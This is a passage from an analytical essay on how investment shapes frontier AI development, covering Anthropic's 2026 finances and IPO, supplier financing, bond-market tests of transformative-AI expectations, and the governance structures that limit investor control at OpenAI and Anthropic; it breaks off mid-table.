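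The company's net losses look far worse, at $42 billion in 2025 and $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but most of this is an accounting effect of its rising share value. Amazon, for instance, holds convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes have a face value of $6.2 billion, but the shares they convert into were worth about $152.8 billion at the price of the November sale, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*. Anthropic must record the rise in the notes' value as an expense, so its reported losses grow when investors value it more highly.

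Mowshowitz found that Anthropic still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Before the accounts were public, PitchBook (2026) had described $126.8 billion as capital already deployed. At the end of June, Anthropic held more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Williams (2026) in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. By the end of September, it could draw on $146.6 billion, including an unused credit line.

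Its promises are much larger than its savings. Reuters found at least $518 billion of compute commitments in the September draft, Mowshowitz put the October total at roughly $800 billion, and the November amendment gives $895.4 billion. (The first figure covers six partners over a decade, while the last runs to 2045 and includes contracts signed after September.) Google's cloud business alone is due about $121.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks down the timing:

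- $69.8 billion falls due in the year from October 2026.
- $447.5 billion, which appears to include that first year, falls due by the end of 2030.
- Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic may be able to avoid some of this, since about $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. But it expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that set no fixed sum. Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic pays for the capacity even if it doesn't use it.

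The first year's bill is slightly more than the roughly $68 billion Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The bills then average around $116 billion a year through 2030.

Much of the cash to meet them came from the share sale in November. The widely reported total of $81.3 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*) covers the 980 million shares in the basic offering, at $83 each. The banks then used their option to buy 147 million more, which took the total to $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. Of that, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price, so Anthropic took in about $117.6 billion before fees. The price valued Anthropic at $1.1 trillion based on the shares that existed then,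 or about $1.5 trillion including all the shares it may still have to issue.

Adding the new money to September's reserves gives about $264 billion. That would pay the contracted compute bills for more than two and a half years even if Anthropic sold nothing. The real period would be shorter, because the company also has staff and other costs, and part of the $264 billion is credit. Still, with that much in reserve, Anthropic could survive holding back a model for several months, so its investors' money gives it some freedom to wait. By about 2029, though, it would need far higher sales or new funding.

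### A supplier that lends to its customer

Some of the money comes from circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a company that then buys the supplier's products. Anthropic's dealings with the chip company Broadcom are an example with published terms.

Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic for about $125.2 billion over five years. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can give Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of cash rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter instead of collecting. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion over five years. Broadcom has sought $60 billion of debt to pay for the chips, so outside lenders supply cash that Anthropic has not yet paid. In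 November, Broadcom also bought $1 billion of Anthropic's shares.

This arrangement gets chips to Anthropic sooner than its own cash would, but it makes the two companies more dependent on each other. If Anthropic's sales fell short of expectations, Broadcom could lose the rent, the value of the notes and the value of its shares together, and might then struggle to repay its own lenders. The arrangement also makes demand harder for outsiders to judge, because an order the seller financed is weaker evidence of demand than one the buyer paid for in cash.

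The demand is still real, since the chips exist and Anthropic's customers pay for what runs on them. The seven suppliers' $26.0 billion of share purchases equals only about 3% of Anthropic's commitments, so most of the money to meet those commitments has to come from elsewhere. But suppliers can attach conditions to their funding that affect the pace of AI progress. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so holding back a product could cost Anthropic funding as well as sales.

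The Bank of England warned about such arrangements in its Financial Stability Report of late November 2026. According to Reuters, it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. It also judged that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expect. The Bank was concerned with financial stability, not the speed of research, but a shock of the kind it describes could also slow AI progress, since lenders who take losses on one developer might stop lending to the others.

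### What goes to safety

Nobody outside the developers knows how much they spend on safety, and the few available figures are mostly assumptions or promises. Company accounts group costs into broad functions such as research or marketing, so they don't list safety researchers' salaries and chips separately from other research costs. In Gan's illustrative split, safety research gets 5% of compute and capability research gets 50%. Five percent of Anthropic's operating expenses would have been nearly $900 million in the third quarter of 2026. A developer growing this fast can spend much more on safety every year without giving it a larger share of total spending.

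The best-known public figure for safety research comes from OpenAI, which pledged in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it broke up the team responsible for that research. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that share.

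Even with full access to the accounts, people would disagree about what counts as safety spending. A developer might use 3% of its research compute to study why models misbehave, 2% to test new models for dangerous abilities, 5% on filters that block misuse and 10% on training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Its safety share would then be 3%, 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on how many of these categories were included. That training makes the product more useful as well as safer, so the developer would pay for most of it even if nobody feared AI. Computer security is just as hard to classify, because it protects a model from both criminals and competitors.

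Safety can cost a company sales, which don't appear in its budget as spending. Anthropic disclosed that customers it had flagged accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue, and warned that tighter enforcement could affect growth, according to EconoTimes. At the third quarter's level of sales, losing all of them would cost $850 million to $1.2 billion a quarter, possibly more than the company spends on safety research. But companies flag customers for fraud and breach of contract as well as for dangerous use, so only part of that would be a cost of safety. Charitable commitments are also hard to count as safety spending. Anthropic has put shares worth about $70 billion at the offering price into a Public Benefit Fund, but a subsidiary still holds them, and public benefit covers much more than safety.

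### Whether money leads or follows

If investors set the pace, they should fund AI because of what they expect it to earn, before it has earned it. That describes Anthropic in 2025, when investors paid most of its costs. By May 2026, when it raised $65 billion in its largest private funding round, investors could point to existing sales. The company's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had risen from $14 billion in February to over $47 billion in May, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

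Anthropic's compute commitments depend much more on expectations. They equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Williams argues that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup them. He thinks it will do so easily if sales keep growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its products is nearly saturated.

The autumn of 2026 offered a partial test of whether investment follows expectations or sales, because Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. About two weeks after Anthropic published the third-quarter figure, investors paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 estimated in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They may have been buying for profits they expected years later. But sales growing 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple in a year,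 so an investor who trusted only proven revenue also had good reason to buy. Investment on this scale is consistent both with expectations driving the pace and with money following sales. Distinguishing the two would require a year in which sales stalled but funding continued, or one in which funding stopped while sales grew, and Anthropic has not yet had either.

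## What market prices say investors expect

Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, but the totals don't show what they expect AI to do. Someone might buy Anthropic's shares because they expect AI to transform the economy soon, or because they expect businesses to pay for a good coding tool. An investor who expects only a good coding tool will stop funding research once it no longer raises sales, while one who expects a transformation may keep funding it for years. Economists have tried to tell these beliefs apart using market prices, especially those of government bonds.

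### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed the best-known test in an online essay and developed it in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The test uses the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Yields on inflation-linked government bonds measure this rate directly.

People save to have money later. If they expect to be far richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, and if they expect to be dead, they have none. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Real interest rates would therefore rise if people expected AI to make everyone rich or if they expected it to kill everyone. Share prices are harder to interpret, because the first expectation might raise them and the second would lower them.

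The rule behind the test is a standard one in economics:

real interest rate = impatience + curvature × consumption growth + yearly risk of death

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year. Curvature measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With a curvature of 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. The table uses a curvature of 1 and an impatience of 1%.

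| What people expect | Impatience | Growth term | Risk of death | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of 2% a year | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Explosive growth of 30% a year | 1% | 30% | 0% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth, 2% yearly risk of extinction | 1% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

With a curvature of 2, the rates would be 5%, 61% and 7% instead. The rates depend heavily on this guess about curvature, but explosive growth raises them greatly under either value.

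Nothing like this had happened when Chow and colleagues wrote their paper. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of minus 2.4% in 2021, and the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong.

The researchers also found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten years, though the data cover only a few decades. No market data exist on extinction risk, so they looked at how individuals respond to news about how long they are likely to live. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life,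 are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

The 31% in the table assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. A small chance of it would raise rates much less. Suppose a bond pays $100, after inflation, in 30 years. At a real rate of 3%, it costs about $41 today. If buyers see a 10% chance that by then they will be dead, or so rich that $100 is worth nothing to them, the bond is worth 10% less to them, or about $37, and its yield rises only to 3.4%. If they put the chance at 50%, the yield rises to 5.4%. Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not confidently expect a transformation, but they do little to show that investors give it no chance.

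### Why real rates rose

Real rates have risen a lot since the essay. In March 2026, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). By August it was around 3% (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The ten-year real rate, which was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

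The chance of transformation or extinction would need to have grown by about a third to explain the whole rise in the 30-year rate, but much of that rise has other causes. Robertson's sources cited government deficits, strong growth, central banks that no longer buy bonds, and borrowing by AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta issued almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August, double their total for all of 2025. Heavy borrowing pushes rates up even if households expect nothing unusual from AI, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that people expect to be rich.

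Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). If AI also accounted for a fifth of the whole rise in the 30-year real rate since 2022, that would correspond to about an 8% chance of transformation. This estimate is rough because ING was explaining a shorter period and yields that were not adjusted for inflation. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank also thought investors might be expecting a productivity boom, as Yasmin (2026) reported in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*.

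Brooks (2026) argues in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that government debt, not AI, pushed long-term yields up. If AI were the cause, he reasons, long-term yields should have fallen when AI shares slumped in early November 2026. The two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the implied yield for years 11 to 20 did not. But *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that on a day in October, three weeks earlier, worries about AI lowered the ten-year yield by 0.09 percentage points, despite high inflation figures that would normally have raised it. A week and a day are too short to settle whether AI raised long-term yields.

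Halperin claims only that real interest rates rule out something like 30% economic growth soon. He thinks 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. He also thinks AI companies could earn much more money, as in the boom of the late 1990s, without growth reaching 30%. So investors can pay for very rapid progress in AI while expecting only moderate changes in the economy.

### Could the believers move the market?

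Even if some investors expect a transformation, bond prices might not reflect it. Halperin says that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars because of such beliefs, but that is little in a market where one government borrows $1.9 trillion a year. To raise interest rates, believers would have to borrow or sell bonds on a huge scale, and everyone who disagreed would gladly lend to them or buy their bonds.

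Chow and colleagues reply that the mistake would be too profitable to last. If investors were wrong about AI, they estimate, there would be at least $1 trillion to gain in US government bonds alone, and large funds search for far smaller opportunities. But a bet on higher rates pays only if other investors change their minds while money still matters. Someone who expects extinction in ten years gains nothing by being right in the tenth year. Someone who expects enormous wealth for all has little use for the winnings. Both need the rest of the market to come round early, and a fund that borrowed to make the bet could run out of money while it waited. (Anyone who made the bet at the end of 2022 would have profited by 2026, since bond prices fall when yields rise, whether or not AI was the reason.)

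The rule may also fail if AI makes only some people rich. Everyone else would still have reason to save, perhaps more than before if they feared losing their jobs. Chow and colleagues answer that wealthy people have more influence on prices, and that an economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everybody. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if growth brought a stream of new products, even very rich people might still want more money. In some economic models, real rates then stay flat.

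Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the predicted effect on interest rates. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, this raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. A year later Maresca published a different model in which AI lowers interest rates.

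### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates has too many causes to reveal much about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) instead studied how US government bond yields changed when investors learned something new. They measured yields for several weeks before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Many of these periods overlapped, so they used a regression to separate the effects.

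Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. Most of it began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders get to try models early. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, results this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%. A second method, which shifts the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window but weak for the longer one.

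They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer at the time of 17 releases and further away at the time of 13. Nearly all the fall in yields came around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. Dropping any one, two or three releases did not reverse this, and the pattern remained when they allowed for other economic news.

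This is the opposite of what the interest-rate test predicts, because faster progress should raise yields. If the rule is right and curvature is 2, investors must have responded to an average release by expecting economic growth to be 0.049 percentage points a year lower. Otherwise, they must have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless wealth, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 points a year, which would wipe out most of ordinary growth. Few people would draw that conclusion from a run of better AI models, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations:

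- Maresca's later model has AI shift wealth towards people who own shares. The people who buy safe bonds may expect to lose income, so they save more.
- Ricardo Caballero argues that rising AI share prices enrich households that save most of their gains. Their savings push interest rates down, which makes further investment in AI cheaper.
- Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, so its bonds become safer.

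The last explanation fits the data least well. If investors thought the government had become safer, the cost of insuring against its default should have fallen around the releases that suggested faster progress, but it mostly did not. The data are not enough to choose between the other two explanations.

The pattern also depends on which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended the study to 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the effects cancelled out when combined. The model's capability and whether its developer was Chinese made no clear difference. Neither did the change in the Metaculus forecast, which had mattered so much in the other study. Investors may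 expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow for their own computers. With so few releases, the difference between open and closed models could also be due to chance.

These results weaken the original test more than they support any particular view of the future. If good news about AI can lower interest rates, low rates do not show that investors expect slow progress. The studies do suggest that bond investors pay attention to the pace of AI progress. Oddly, the share prices of Nvidia and of large American companies in general moved little around the same releases.

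### What company valuations implied

*Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 post, argued from the valuations of AI companies that investors saw AI as valuable but no more transformative than the search engine. Nvidia was then worth $2.5 trillion, even though an AI that could design chips would make its engineers unnecessary. OpenAI was worth $260 billion and Anthropic $61.5 billion. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, was worth $32 billion. If investors had been paying for a chance at superintelligence, OpenAI's valuation would have made sense only if it were four times as likely as Anthropic to build it. A more natural explanation, according to the post, was that they were paying for OpenAI's famous brand and many users, which might make it the next Google or Facebook.

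Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation partly supports this. If superintelligence would be worth $100 trillion to whoever built it, that valuation is fair if the company has about a one in 3,000 chance of building it. Investors were willing to bet on the company, but the price they paid didn't imply that it was likely to succeed.

The post also predicted that investors would demand profits in the next recession or bear market. Developers would then move people and computing power from research to products such as customer-service chatbots, and progress would slow. The post predicted this would happen within 12 to 18 months. It assumed that an AI able to do AI research would not pay for itself until it led to something much greater.

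Readers replied that frontier AI did not depend on start-up investors. Google had just caught up with or passed OpenAI, and it could pay for AI out of its profits. If money ran short, Microsoft could support OpenAI and Amazon could support Anthropic, and the American and Chinese governments might step in for fear of losing the race. One reader doubted that OpenAI could change course even if its investors wanted it to. It was already trying to raise revenue, so the main way left to improve its profits was to cut research, and it planned to own data centres that would be hard to repurpose. These replies suggest that a crash would affect which companies build frontier AI more than whether it gets built. Progress could still slow, because Google would have less reason to hurry with fewer rivals.

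Valuations have since moved far from those in the post. *AI 2027*, a scenario from Lifland's group that the post called somewhat unrealistic about finance, put OpenAI's value at $1 trillion within about a year. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by March 2026. Anthropic's value rose about eighteenfold, to $1.1 trillion in November 2026, although it was never as famous as OpenAI. Investors were evidently paying for something other than fame, which could be either the prospect of superintelligence or Anthropic's fast-growing sales.

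Developers started earning far more money roughly when the post predicted, but their research didn't slow down. The post had treated products and research as rivals for the same resources. Both do need chips, but a model that writes code well can be sold to customers and also help its developer build the next model.

In autumn 2026, the market came close to the bear market the post described. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% and the Nasdaq index fell 17.9%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that one cause was American voters backing limits on data centres. On 4 December, Nvidia fell nearly 8% more after reports that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets and that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia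 drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4%* (2026).

Some of the fall in Nvidia's value had causes other than a loss of faith in AI. Limits on data centres reduce chip sales however good the models are, and Nvidia's late filing was a problem specific to the company. Anthropic also completed its record share sale during the slump, so investors were still willing to fund an AI developer while the value of the industry's main chip supplier was halving.

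### What a fall in funding would do to forecasts

The model that Whitfill and colleagues built gives a way to estimate how far a fall in funding would delay AI progress. Its formula for the time horizon, the length of task an AI agent completes half the time, is:

new growth rate of time horizon = old growth rate × (new growth rate of compute ÷ old growth rate of compute)

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. The table applies the formula to the time needed to go from tasks that take a person a working day to tasks that take a working month, an increase of about 4.4 doublings.

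| Compute doubles every | Time horizon doubles every | From one-day to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (the past trend) | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 12 months | 14 months | 5.1 years |
| 24 months | 28 months | 10.2 years |

The bottom row shows what would happen if spending stopped growing and better chips doubled compute per dollar every two years. Forecasts could slip by most of a decade without any developer shrinking.

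Delays are longer for harder milestones, because a developer reaches the easier ones before the slowdown starts. They are also longer if the AI has to be more reliable. Under OpenAI's spending forecast, the delay for month-long tasks grows from four years to seven if the AI has to complete them 80% of the time instead of 50%.

The main evidence for the formula comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family uses the same methods at several sizes, so differences within a family come mostly from compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that the time horizon rose with compute at a fairly steady rate over a roughly ten-thousandfold range, but levelled off somewhat at the top. This may mean that extra compute helps less than the formula assumes. If so, both cuts and increases in funding would have smaller effects on progress.

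The formula also implies that progress stops completely if compute stops growing, which is hard to believe when AI does much of the research. An extension of the model adds research labour, both human and AI. Suppose compute had been quadrupling each year and methods improving 3.5-fold, and that labour and compute matter equally for finding new methods. If compute then froze while labour kept quadrupling, progress would continue at about a quarter of its old pace. If labour grew at twice that rate, progress would continue at about half its old pace. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because the AI doing research runs on the same compute that has stopped growing.

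### Forecasts of AI are also forecasts of investment

A prediction that the past trend in AI abilities will continue is partly a prediction about spending, because growth in compute produced much of that trend. A developer that spends $30 billion a year on compute and triples its spending annually, as OpenAI has recently done, would be spending $810 billion a year after three years and $7.3 trillion after five. Anyone who expects the trend to last five more years has to expect that somebody will spend about that much, or that better methods will make it unnecessary.

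Investors use such forecasts to decide what to fund, so the forecasts can be self-fulfilling. If investors lose confidence, the compute does not get built, and the pessimistic forecasts come true. The same technology could therefore advance at quite different speeds depending on what investors believed at the start.

Interest rates can strengthen or weaken this loop. In Caballero's account, a boom in AI shares creates savings that lower rates and keep the boom going. Matt King, founder of the research firm Satori Insights, instead predicts in a note quoted by Robertson that real rates will keep rising until they "choke off the borrowing" that drives them. Higher rates make distant profits less valuable. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $85 today at a real rate of 1.6%, $74 at 3%, and only $7 at the 31% that goes with explosive growth. If every investor became certain that AI was about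 to transform the economy, developers might find it harder to raise money for the remaining research unless they could promise to repay it very soon.

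## What power investors have over a developer's decisions

Investors can slow a developer down by refusing to pay for more chips, but they have a much harder time speeding one up against the wishes of the people who run it. If a chief executive held back a model for a year, shareholders who objected would have to force its release or replace the chief executive, and the main American developers have rules that stop outside shareholders from doing either. Investors can still put pressure on a developer through the staff, suppliers and future funders it depends on.

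### The levers

At an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive, so holders of more than half the votes can eventually replace any of them. A large investor may also negotiate a seat on the board. Founders can weaken these powers by keeping shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors accept having less voting power because they want to own the companies. Technology companies with several share classes have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, though perhaps only because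 the most promising founders can demand the most votes.

Shareholders can also sue directors for neglecting their duties. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, rarely overturn an informed decision by directors who had nothing personal to gain from it. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so the law requires their directors to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. That makes it even harder to win a case against a director who delayed a model for safety.

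Lenders have no votes, but their loan terms can force a developer's decision. For example, a loan agreement might require the developer to keep $20 billion in cash and let the lender demand early repayment if it falls short. Suppose the developer has $26 billion, and holding back a model leaves it $2 billion short on its bills each month. It will reach the $20 billion limit in three months, regardless of how dangerous its directors think the model is.

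An investor that supplies computing power can refuse to provide more. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its role as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in October 2025, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI can now buy elsewhere if Microsoft refuses, but it can pay for that purchase only by earning or raising much more money.

Investors can also decline to fund the next round if they dislike a developer's plans, or set conditions in advance. Google has set revenue targets for Anthropic, for example, and Augment reports that Amazon's commitment of up to $33 billion includes instalments that depend on milestones.

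Employees who take much of their pay in shares have the same interest in the company's value as other investors. An engineer who holds $5 million of shares loses $1.5 million if a delay cuts the company's value by 30%. Unlike most investors, employees can stop the work by leaving. But they don't all want faster development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused them of "gambling with our lives" (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*).

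### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. At that time a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft was the largest investor, but it had no board seat and no vote.

The board held out for less than a week. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in protest. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, tried to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her as well. Microsoft then hired Altman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI. On 20 November, nearly 600 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned (Zahn, 2023, *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*). They included Ilya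 Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees eventually signed (Fortune, 2023). On 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors left. Microsoft joined the new board as an observer without a vote (Metz, 2023).

Microsoft's offer worked because OpenAI's employees were willing to leave. Microsoft also had the chips and the rights to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much the same work there. Without the staff's support, Microsoft could have threatened to withhold money or computing power, but that would have taken longer and damaged its own investment. Fortune (2023) attributed the outcome to the threat of a brain drain and noted that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, had also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee. A company that had never invested in OpenAI could therefore have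 hired the staff too.

Employees had money at stake too. They had been about to sell some of their shares to investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that deal in doubt. The letter doesn't show how many signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many for the money, and how many because their colleagues had signed.

These events are often cited as proof that investors control AI developers. They do show that an investor with no legal authority can prevail over directors who have full authority, but they are a poor test of the claim that investors would fire a chief executive who slowed down. The board gave a lack of candour as its reason, not the speed of research, and Microsoft was trying to keep the chief executive employed. Staff might also not support a chief executive who slowed research, though those who share Coxon's fears might.

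### OpenAI's present controls

OpenAI first proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. In October 2025 they accepted a revised plan, after more than a year of talks described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. At that point the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

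The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, called Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what it can do:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
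- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) warns investors that the OpenAI Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board.

OpenAI's shareholders have one way to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by former OpenAI staff and legal advocates, explains that a two-thirds shareholder vote can dismiss a director, but shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With the stakes of October 2025 and one vote per share, the Foundation held 26% of the votes, so investors acting without it would need about nine-tenths of the rest. They would need Microsoft's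 support, because the remaining shareholders together held only 47%. If the vote succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

Firing the chief executive has also become harder. In 2023 it took four of the six directors. It now takes two-thirds of the company's directors who are not employees, according to the law professor David Schizer's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, as reported by Shopifreaks. All but two of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by a group critical of the restructuring. That gives the company nine directors, eight of them apart from Altman. Six of the eight must agree to dismiss him, so three can keep him in office. The Foundation could get around this by replacing the company's directors, but its own board is made up almost entirely of the same people.

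The Foundation also has financial reasons to favour speed. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That figure includes a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that these interests could bias the safety committee towards releasing models quickly. The law forbids the committee from considering the money, but outsiders cannot observe whether its members do.

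### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's stated public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
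| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust has five seats, and in October 2026 four were filled, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not one built around AI safety.

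The founders' single share elects the directors whom the trust does not choose, and it decides most other questions that go to a shareholder vote. New stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would give public shareholders more influence. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Public shareholders would then have far more say on ordinary matters, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

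According to Lichtenberg, the founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic but still more than half of the votes on most matters. A slowdown would then cost them less personally, although each founder's remaining shares would be worth about $4 billion at November's sale price.

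The trust's directors, as a majority of the board, could dismiss Amodei, but investors could not make them do it. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would give a formal role to employees, who decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023. If they feared for the value of their shares, they might help the founders defeat a trust that wanted to stop a release, but they might equally refuse.

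Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that one aim of the founders' extra votes was to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Anthropic evidently expected some pressure, or at least thought it worth guarding against. In its filing, it also tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

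### Who could fire a chief executive for slowing down

Founders also hold most of the votes at the other large American developers. Google's parent, Alphabet, gives ten votes to each founder share, so Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes. They could dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but the other shareholders could not do so without the support of at least one of them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes with less than 15% of the shares. Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX, xAI's parent company.

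| Developer | Who could remove the chief executive | Could outside shareholders do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-thirds of non-employee directors, whom the Foundation appoints | No |
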